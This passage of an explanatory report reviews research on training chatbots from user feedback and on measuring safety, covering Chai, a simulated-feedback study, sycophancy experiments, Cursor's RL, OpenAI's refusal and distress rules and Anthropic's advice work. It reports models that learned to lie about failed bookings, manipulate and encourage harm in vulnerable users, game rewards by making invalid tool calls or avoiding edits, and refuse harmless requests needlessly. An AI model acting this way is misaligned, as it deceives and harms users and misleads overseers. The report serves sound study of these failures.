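The percentages are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best version raised that to about 13%. The label that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, so even two measures of engagement can lead to different choices of answer. The margins of error on the last column are about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the second label could be chance, but the first label's deficit is less likely to be.

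Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, and training the reward model to predict four-star answers had no clear effect on conversation length. Training it to avoid answers with one or two stars lengthened conversations by about 10%.

The exact figures call for some caution. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the body of the paper is about 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. The preprint also has unfilled placeholders where some results should be. Still, most of its A/B tests showed gains, so there is little doubt that the method increased engagement.

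Irvine and colleagues didn't measure what the extra conversation did to users.

### Training on simulated approval

Training a model on users' approval can teach it new behaviour, which choosing among four answers can't do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such training with simulated users, because repeatedly releasing a possibly harmful model to real people would have been costly and ethically difficult.

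The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users played by a second language model, which also rated the answers. The researchers used the best- and worst-rated conversations as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the disapproved ones less likely. This method suits real products because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, whereas many other methods need two answers to the same question to compare. The researchers repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

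The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of answers that supported them. The trained model encouraged them and sometimes explained how to do it. In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

In the booking setting, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

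In the last setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setting is unrealistic.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued, although the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. The researchers also found it in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

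The simulation assumes that some users reward harmful answers, so it can't show how many real users do, but a small share was enough to produce harmful behaviour in training. In a further experiment in the therapy setting, the researchers made only some users "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and disapproved of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. The result also held when the descriptions didn't identify these users as gullible.

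A simplified calculation shows why training produces this split. Suppose approval scores +1 and disapproval −1. If the model gives everyone cautious advice, 98% approve and 2% disapprove, so the average is 0.96. If it encourages everyone, the average is −0.96, so a model that had to treat all users the same would stay cautious. But if it can tell the two groups apart and give each what it likes, the average is 1.00. Only targeting gains the extra 0.04, so training keeps pushing the model towards it.

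### Why harm to 2% of users barely moves an average

Now suppose a developer measures the share of good answers before and after such an update. The update makes the assistant slightly better for most people and much worse for the vulnerable 2%. (The percentages in the table are invented.)

| Users | Share of users | Good answers before | Good answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 2% | 95% | 25% |
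| Others | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| All | 100% | 95% | 95.6% |

The change in the average is

0.02 × (−70) + 0.98 × 2 = −1.4 + 1.96 = +0.56 percentage points.

The developer sees a small improvement. If the answers to other users had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by only 1.4 points. When comparing 1,000 answers from each version, the standard error of the difference is about one point, so a fall of that size could easily pass for noise. Each set of 1,000 would include about 20 answers to vulnerable users, of which 19 would be good in the old version and 5 in the new one. That drop would be obvious if the developer looked at those 20 separately, but they would first have to know which users to look at.

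An A/B test that measured approval would be even more misleading. If the harmful answers raised the vulnerable users' thumbs-up rate from 50% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would count in favour of releasing the update.

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and often found little change from the original model, even when all the users in training were gameable. When only 2% were gameable, they found no difference. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

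The 2% is also a share of therapy conversations, and every user in those conversations is tempted to do something harmful. If such conversations made up 1% of production traffic, the targeted users would account for only 0.02% of it. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade with a smaller share of gameable users, but they didn't test a mixture resembling all of a real assistant's traffic. These users might appear in such a mixture too rarely for a model to learn to treat them differently.

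### Mitigations that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harm. Even when this data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the model had become safer.

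They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including one with a longer set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. This is harder to detect, because a user without a ticket will eventually discover the lie, while one who was talked out of a trip may never suspect anything.

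In the therapy and political settings, the filter model recognized most of the harmful answers and removed many conversations. The trained model still became harmful because it learned from borderline conversations that the filter had let through, and its answers became more harmful than the ones in those conversations. Even a fairly accurate filter can therefore leave enough borderline material to make a model harmful.

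Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence about the model's motives, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. But a reviewer who trusted such explanations could easily approve bad advice.

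The main objection to the study is that its users weren't people. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful answers. They also point to a 2023 news report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot made by Chai. They suggest that training for engagement could have contributed to that chatbot's behaviour, but they have no direct evidence that it did.

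### Sycophantic advice tested on people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence from people. It reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, that measured how much people liked sycophantic advice and how it affected their judgement. The experiments didn't involve training a model on approval.

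In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint with the same title, also by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, both versions of the assistant ran on GPT-4o. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Participants then answered a questionnaire, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7.

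| Measure in the live chat | Sycophantic version compared with the other |
|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again for similar questions | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −10% |

Developers normally log ratings and return visits, which are similar to the first two rows, but they don't normally log the last two. An A/B test between these versions would probably have favoured the sycophantic one.

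The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined conflicts. Participants' belief that they were right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and their willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. In letters to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice.

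Changing how friendly the reply sounded didn't significantly alter these effects on judgement, so a developer can't solve the problem just by making an assistant less warm. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't help either. They trusted it less than when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

The experiments compared the sycophantic assistant only with one that disapproved of whatever the user had done, not with a neutral one. Some people in the live chat may have been in the right, in which case the disapproving assistant gave them bad advice. Participants answered immediately, so we don't know how long the effects lasted. Most of the measures were of intentions, and people who say they will apologize don't always do it. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that the advice misled people, because the forum's readers had at least agreed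 on who was at fault in them.

The experiments still suggest that people can prefer advice that makes their judgement worse, which Williams and colleagues had to assume in their simulation. The effects persisted after the experimenters accounted for participants' age, personality and attitudes to AI, so the people who reward bad advice may be a much larger group than a vulnerable 2%.

### Cursor's training on accepted code

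The best case for training on user reactions comes from programming. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts what a programmer will type or change next. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. The model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

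0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training teaches the model to stay silent when a suggestion will probably be unwelcome. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model can go on to suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

The training calculation works only on reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly releases a new version, collects reactions and updates the model. Releasing a version and collecting reactions takes about two hours or less each time. Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

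If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30. The new model would show 79, and programmers would again accept about 30, but they would ignore only 49 instead of 70. That is an improvement if the accepted code was as good as before, but Jain doesn't report a separate measure of code quality.

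Cursor later used similar training for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. The faster responses may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction, since Chai found that delaying each answer by one second made conversations about 3% shorter.

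Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as the one that reads files. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

In the other case, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. To use invented numbers, if an edit has a 40% chance of earning +1 and a 60% chance of earning −1, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking a question, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

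Both exploits worked because the model could avoid a likely penalty by doing something that scored zero. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion when it was unsure, whereas a programmer who asks Composer for a change still needs it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model's cheating is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. They describe each exploit as a kind of bug report. This is plausible when the model writes code that doesn't run, but much less plausible for the people in Cheng's live chat, who left more convinced that they had been right and more willing to use the assistant again.

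### When a reaction is a fair measure of benefit

A reaction is most informative when the user can see and judge the result before reacting. Code completion comes close to this, because a programmer can usually read a short suggestion in a second or two. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimized its Copilot assistant for accepted suggestions, but realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple ones. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% increase with its new model. This measure detects when a programmer accepts code and soon deletes it, but not when accepted code contains a security flaw that goes unnoticed.

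The simulated booking is a less obvious failure, because it is easy to check whether the user has a ticket. But the user gave a rating before finding out, when they could see only the model's claim, and would have given a very different rating at the airport.

Personal advice is harder for users to judge. Someone who asks whether to apologize to their sister can't see what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and the effects may take months to appear. The advice can also change the standard by which the user judges it. In Cheng's experiments, people described the assistant as objective or fair about as often when it just took their side as when it didn't.

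Another difficulty is that most users don't react at all, and those who do aren't typical. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates what a user thinks of an answer from whether the user does anything that the developer can log. In the paper's model, a user copies an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to act. For a group of users,

share who copy = share who like the answer × share of those who then copy it.

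Suppose 80% of users like a piece of code and 80% like a comforting reply, but half of the satisfied users copy the code and 5% copy the reply. The copy rates are then 40% and 4%, and a model trained on them would learn that the code is ten times as good as the reply. If the developer knew what share of satisfied users copied each kind of answer, it could divide each copy rate by that share and recover the 80% for both.

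A correction of this kind recovers what users liked, which is useful for code and may be misleading for advice.

Follow-up messages contain more information than clicks. A user who writes "no, I meant last year's figures" has told the developer what was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on this kind of reply in real conversations. In an example with the open model Qwen3-8B, follow-ups unrelated to the previous answer produced a training signal close to zero, so at least some irrelevant messages barely affect training. The method would probably help least with sycophancy, because users who have just been told they are right have little reason to correct the assistant.

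### Delaying feedback, capping it or using it to find failures

One proposed remedy is to ask users for ratings later. A rating given a month after the conversation could reflect whether a user's business failed or their sister forgave them. The closest evidence comes from coding, where Cursor and GitHub now measure whether the work users accept remains in use. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will be judging a finished result. They are adapting their training accordingly but haven't yet reported results.

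Delayed ratings would be much harder to use for advice. Fewer people would answer, and those who had stopped using the product might not answer at all. A company that released a new version every five hours would go through 144 versions in 30 days, so the ratings would describe a model it had already replaced. People might also misjudge the advice a month later. Someone a chatbot persuaded to cut off a friend may still believe the friend deserved it. Williams and colleagues warn that training towards later rewards could make manipulation more effective as the methods improve, although their own attempts with conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to show this.

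A developer could instead cap the weight of user feedback in the total reward. In the earlier example of the mediocre business plan, a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.1 was harmless because the primary signal clearly preferred the frank answer. But if the primary signal gives both answers 0.70 while users rate the frank one 0.50 and the flattering one 0.80, even a weight of 0.01 is enough to change the result:

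frank: 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.698

flattering: 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.701

A cap on a signal's weight protects users only where another signal can detect the bad answer. The failed attempt with 75% safety data suggests the same, although it limited the share of training examples rather than a weight. The safety data covered general requests, so the model could learn to answer those well and still exploit gameable users in the therapy setting.

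The most cautious option is to use feedback only to find failures. A thumbs-down prompts someone to read the conversation or adds it to a test set, but the model is never rewarded for avoiding one. Anthropic used feedback conversations as test material in its 2026 work on relationship advice. Chai's star ratings offer some indirect support for this approach, since low ratings were more useful than top ones for choosing answers, though only for making conversations longer.

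This approach removes the direct incentive to please users, but people rarely complain about flattery. Developers would have to sample highly rated conversations as well, particularly those about relationships, health and money, and have someone other than the user judge the advice. Williams and colleagues likewise recommend inspecting outputs from the conversations used in training, which only the developer can do. This review is slow and expensive, and most of the conversations would be fine.

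## OpenAI's rules for refusals and for users in distress, 2025–2026

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI rewrote two sets of rules for ChatGPT, one for requests that could help someone do harm and one for users who may be suicidal, delusional or too attached to the chatbot. OpenAI measured ChatGPT's answers to distressed users in production traffic and published the results. It tested its new approach to refusals on real prompts, but it hasn't said that a finding from traffic led to the change.

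### The trouble with yes-or-no refusals

OpenAI used to train its models to answer a request in full if it looked harmless and refuse if it looked harmful. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how this failed with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When they asked in dry technical language what electrical equipment would reliably ignite a small amount of firework material from a distance, o3 gave full specifications. It refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly, so a user could get the details by rephrasing the question.

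Dual-use requests can come from people with harmless or harmful aims, such as a fireworks technician or a bomb maker. Any yes-or-no rule handles these requests badly. A model that refuses every question about virology can't help students of the subject, and one that answers them all may help someone build a weapon.

OpenAI introduced a method it calls safe completion with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method judges the answer instead of the request, and the model should help as much as it can without breaking the safety policy. In response to a question about fireworks, GPT-5 declined to give numbers but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the equipment's manufacturer.

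The policy also changed from refusing requests that seemed to seek advice or instructions for wrongdoing to a test of "meaningful facilitation", which means whether the answer would make it materially easier to do harm. ChatGPT may now describe in general terms how thieves steal cars, for example, but may not explain how to steal one. If a user clearly states an intention to hurt someone, the model should still refuse, even when the information is general enough to give to anyone else.

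### Rewarding answers that are both safe and helpful

Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt together with the written policy and records its reasoning and answer. A judge model removes unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains the new model to produce the remaining ones from the prompt alone, without the policy. The examples include full answers to harmless questions, general guidance on restricted subjects, and refusals that give a short reason and suggest alternatives.

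The second stage is reinforcement learning. One reward model scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 for a serious violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1, and gives credit both for doing what the user asked and for offering a useful alternative. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s.

In the weighted sum described earlier, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the scores instead largely prevents this, as four hypothetical answers to a dangerous request illustrate.

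| Answer | h | s | h × s | Average of h and s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Instructions with some details missing | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With an average, full instructions score almost as well as a bare refusal. With a product they score zero, however helpful they are.

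The general explanation wins under both rules, but the product has a weakness when the model can't find a good alternative. The incomplete instructions break the policy and still beat the bare refusal by 0.32 to 0.10. An answer with scores h and s beats a perfectly safe refusal with helpfulness h₀ whenever

s > h₀ / h,

which in this case means any safety score above 0.125. The design therefore relies on the model being able to think of something both useful and safe. This may be why Yuan and colleagues found the method especially well suited to stronger models. It may also explain a small drop in safety on malicious requests about illegal activity in one of their experiments, although they think the additional failures were mostly mild.

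### Tests on real prompts

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 anonymized, safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The first comparison is better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many ways besides safety training.

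In the experimental pair of models, safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Safe answers to malicious requests became more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was higher than o3's by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Some of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale. A bare refusal scores 1, while a refusal with suitable alternatives can score 3, so a model that has learned to add alternatives will score higher whether or not users want them. The judgements of outside reviewers, who never saw OpenAI's policy, are more convincing. They compared answers to 2,000 of the prompts and found the safe-completion version of the experimental model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version 30% of the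 time, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's.

GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Yuan and colleagues give reasons for the change such as the fireworks question and newer models' growing ability to handle subtle cases. They don't cite a count of refusals in production traffic. Their "production comparisons" compare released models on saved prompts, so they don't show how often ChatGPT had been refusing harmless requests, or how much that changed. OpenAI may well have had such counts internally.

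Researchers are still testing ways to improve on a plain refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by adding explanations and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses.

OpenAI's public rules changed in the same direction as its training. The April 2025 version of its *Model Spec* contains several sample answers that consist only of an apology and a refusal. OpenAI had rewritten them by the October 2025 version.

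| Request | Recommended answer in April | Recommended answer in October |
|---|---|---|
| Taunts to use on a gay schoolmate | Bare refusal | Refuses, and offers jokes that don't put anyone down |
| Reasons to put Christians in camps | Bare refusal | Refuses, and offers to discuss the history of religious persecution |
| An advert for a roommate that excludes white people | Bare refusal | Writes the advert without the exclusion |
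| The volume of a bomb the user wants to build | Bare refusal | Refuses, and states that it can't calculate quantities for explosives |

### Writing rules for distress

For users in distress, OpenAI followed the five steps outlined earlier: define, measure, check with experts, change and measure again. It began with psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. All three are rare as a share of use but involve many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

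OpenAI next defined good and bad answers precisely enough to measure them. For emotional reliance, this meant distinguishing healthy use from an exclusive attachment that harms someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. OpenAI then used these definitions to train the model. It also changed the product, for example by expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. It released the new default model, an updated GPT-5, on 3 October 2025.

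In April, OpenAI's Model Spec had a short section on self-harm. Under its rules, the assistant must not encourage self-harm, should convey that the user isn't alone, and should advise immediate help if the danger is imminent. The section's only example was a user who asks directly for painless ways to die.

By 27 October, OpenAI had extended the rule to delusions and mania and to indirect signs of suicide risk. In one new example, a user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay rent, and asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should respond to the possible danger and not name a shop. In another, a user believes that newscasters on television can read their thoughts. The assistant should acknowledge the feeling without endorsing the belief and, if the user is distressed, suggest talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

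OpenAI also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", under which the assistant may not encourage a relationship that weakens someone's desire for human company. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT in a strategy paper that leaked earlier in the year. The new rule is hard to reconcile with that view, and probably with targets for daily use as well.

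OpenAI published these changes 24 days after it released the model trained to behave this way. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and much of the Spec summarizes other work on safety and policy. In this case, OpenAI probably trained the model using the detailed guides it had written with clinicians, and the public rules followed. OpenAI said the additions made longstanding goals more explicit.

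Besides responding to traffic, OpenAI revises the Model Spec because of public feedback, problems noticed in development and testing, policy changes and new products, which it lists as the usual causes. Later revisions added principles for users under 18 and, in August 2026, guidance on handling false premises, but OpenAI's release notes don't connect the August changes to any measurement of use.

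### The fall in production traffic

OpenAI estimated that, after the update, answers falling short of its definitions were 65% less common than with the 15 August version of GPT-5 in challenging conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The estimated reduction was also 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance.

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI hasn't published the rates behind them. A 65% fall would leave 3.5% of answers about suicide poor if 10% had been poor in August, but only 0.35% if 1% had been. The German news report *ChatGPT*, from heise online, took the overall range of 65 to 80% to mean that more than 20% of answers still fell short. That would be true only if every answer had been poor to begin with.

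The way OpenAI finds these conversations could also affect the result. To catch enough of them, OpenAI accepts that its detection system will pick up some ordinary conversations by mistake. Suppose the system selects 1,000 conversations and half are really about distress. If the model mishandles 10% of that half and none of the others, the measured failure rate is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If a later version selects 1,000 conversations of which only a quarter are about distress, the measured rate falls to 2.5%, although the model hasn't improved. OpenAI could rule this out by using the same system on both samples, and it may have done so.

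OpenAI attributes the 65% improvement on suicide and self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so retraining may account for only part of it.

### Scores on deliberately hard tests

OpenAI also tested the August and October models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Language models graded the answers.

| Area | Acceptable answers, August | Acceptable answers, October | Fall in bad answers |
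|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | about 90% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | about 60% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 95% |

heise online read the 27% and 92% as shares of real conversations about psychosis and mania. If that were right, ChatGPT would have mishandled nearly three-quarters of them in August, but OpenAI had picked these conversations for their difficulty.

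The test scores can't be converted into production figures either, because the relationship between the two depends on which conversations OpenAI put in each test. Bad answers fell by more on the test than in production traffic for psychosis and emotional reliance, but by slightly less for suicide.

OpenAI's system cards include the same kind of test, called Production Benchmarks, in which graders check whether each answer breaks the company's policy. These test sets are full of the old model's known failures, so they can greatly exaggerate progress. Suppose an old and a new model each mishandle a random 5% of 10,000 conversations. On a test built from the old model's 500 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one about 95%, even though the two are equally good.

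The October improvement can't all be an illusion of this kind, since results in production traffic and clinicians' ratings also improved. But scores on the older tests in the same system card rose much less or fell slightly. The score for non-violent illegal activity rose from 72% to 80%, while the extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a separate test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44%. These two declines are small and may be due to chance.

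The August model was also at a disadvantage because OpenAI graded it on tests created after its release, so a low score partly reflects its failure to follow definitions that OpenAI hadn't finished writing. OpenAI acknowledged a similar effect, which it considers small, when it published a broader set of tests based on the Model Spec in March 2026. The August model may have scored higher on suicide and self-harm because OpenAI had worked on them for longer. Its models had been trained not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

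### What the clinicians found

All these figures come from OpenAI's own measurements, and OpenAI also decided what counts as a bad answer and trained the model to avoid it. A model could therefore follow OpenAI's guides more closely without helping people more.

OpenAI's best evidence comes from clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers. They judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on psychosis and other mental health problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI doesn't explain why it compared the October model with GPT-4o here but with the August version of GPT-5 elsewhere.

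The choice of baseline matters because OpenAI considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. If it was, the clinicians, who compared the new model with GPT-4o, should have seen a larger improvement than the automated graders did. They saw a smaller one in all three areas. The clinicians and graders may have assessed different conversations, so this doesn't prove that the graders were too lenient, but the clinicians' figures better indicate how much improvement an expert would notice.

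The clinicians also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time. How bad that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

OpenAI describes agreement of 71 to 77% between clinicians as fair but doesn't report how often they rated answers undesirable, which is needed to calculate κ. At 74% agreement, the middle of the range, κ would be 0.48 (moderate) if clinicians rated half of all answers undesirable, because they would agree by chance 50% of the time. If they rated only a fifth undesirable, chance agreement would rise to 68% and κ would fall to about 0.19 (poor).

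Some disagreement is unavoidable, because therapists differ on how directly to challenge a delusion. OpenAI had to settle the written definitions where its experts disagreed, so a score of 92% shows agreement with that one set of definitions. The clinicians aren't fully independent, because they belong to a network that OpenAI assembled, but the outside studies mentioned earlier also found that later models handled such conversations more safely than GPT-4o.

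### Sending sensitive messages to another model

Retraining the default model doesn't help someone who has chosen a different one. OpenAI addressed this with the message routing it had begun testing in September 2025. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Turley compared this routing to the way ChatGPT already sends difficult questions to reasoning models.

With the October update, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, its newly retrained default model, to give users helpful answers more quickly, according to the company announcement quoted in CIOL's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5 Instant to Manage Sensitive Interactions*. People using older models could then also benefit from the new training in these conversations.

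Routing can be unwelcome, though. A GPT-4o user who mentioned a bad day might suddenly get an answer in a different tone, without the notice that comes with Fable 5's fallback. A mistaken switch is less serious than a refusal, but it can feel like a rebuke to someone who was only describing their feelings. OpenAI hasn't published how often it routes messages or how many of those messages needed routing.

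The complaint lost some of its force once OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Remembering warning signs

Some dangers aren't visible in any single message. A user might write on Monday that they want to make a former colleague suffer, then start a new conversation on Thursday to ask when an office building closes. The question seems harmless without the context of Monday's message.

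OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes what the company calls safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, and ChatGPT can use it later if a serious concern arises. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalization. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

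In tests designed to imitate high-risk situations across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice danger building within one long conversation, where safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others.

These percentages leave out the starting point and are hard to compare with earlier results. In October 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. If the 50% increase is relative, the score on the new test must have started at 67% or lower, so the new test was probably much harder. Readers who saw only the announcements might think ChatGPT had got worse in between.

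OpenAI also evaluated the notes. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could come from trivial flaws in nearly all the notes, or from 78% scoring 5 and 22% scoring 2. The difference matters to users because a note that wrongly records a threat could make ChatGPT treat them as a possible threat in later conversations. The announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct a note.

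### The cost of too much caution

More attention to indirect signs will lead to more false alarms. The person in the Model Spec who has lost their job and wants a rope may be suicidal, or may be moving out and need to tie a mattress to a car. In another example, a user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for cheap flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI wants the assistant to suggest resting and talking to someone they trust, and it treats only listing the flights as a violation.

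This can be reasonable even when the user is probably fine. If an unnecessary expression of concern has a cost of 1 and a missed emergency has a cost of C, caution is worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above

1 / (1 + C).

With C at 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. At that threshold, the assistant could treat a thousand people as at risk for each one in danger, and some of them may stop telling it anything personal. A developer needs to know both how often this happens and how many emergencies the model handles well.

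The figures OpenAI published in October 2025 don't include such a count. The system card tests check only that an answer isn't unsafe, so an assistant that replied to every message with a hotline number would probably do very well on them. The Model Spec offers some protection. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the assistant changes the subject when someone admits to suicidal thoughts, so a cautious model should keep talking to the user even if it won't do what they asked.

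OpenAI addressed the problem more directly in May 2026, when it compared everyday chats with and without safety summaries and found broadly comparable quality and no meaningful user preference. This is encouraging for most people, but few everyday chats involve anyone with a worrying history. The users most likely to suffer from too much caution are those who went through a bad period, recovered and now want ordinary help. OpenAI could test for excess caution by sampling conversations in which a summary changed ChatGPT's answer and asking clinicians how many of those users had needed the extra care.

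## Anthropic's retraining of Claude on relationship advice, 2026

OpenAI gave only relative reductions for its production traffic, but Anthropic published more of the underlying numbers in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (30 April 2026). Anthropic measured how often Claude was sycophantic in production traffic towards people who wanted advice about their own lives, looked at when this happened, generated training data to correct it and tested the new models. The re-test is the weak point, because it can't show whether the new data caused the improvement.

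### From a million conversations to about 1,130

Anthropic began with a random sample of claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users. A classifier then identified personal guidance conversations, which Anthropic defined as those in which people ask what they themselves should do. This would include someone asking whether to end a long-distance relationship, but not a general question about whether such relationships usually last.

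| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,000,000 |
| Unique users only | about 639,000 |
| Personal guidance | 37,657 |
| Guidance about relationships (12%) | about 4,500 |
| Sycophantic answers about relationships (25%) | about 1,130 |

The last two rows follow from the percentages Anthropic published. The final figure is about one in 565 of the conversations left after the second step, so even a failing that is common in relationship advice is rare in overall traffic.

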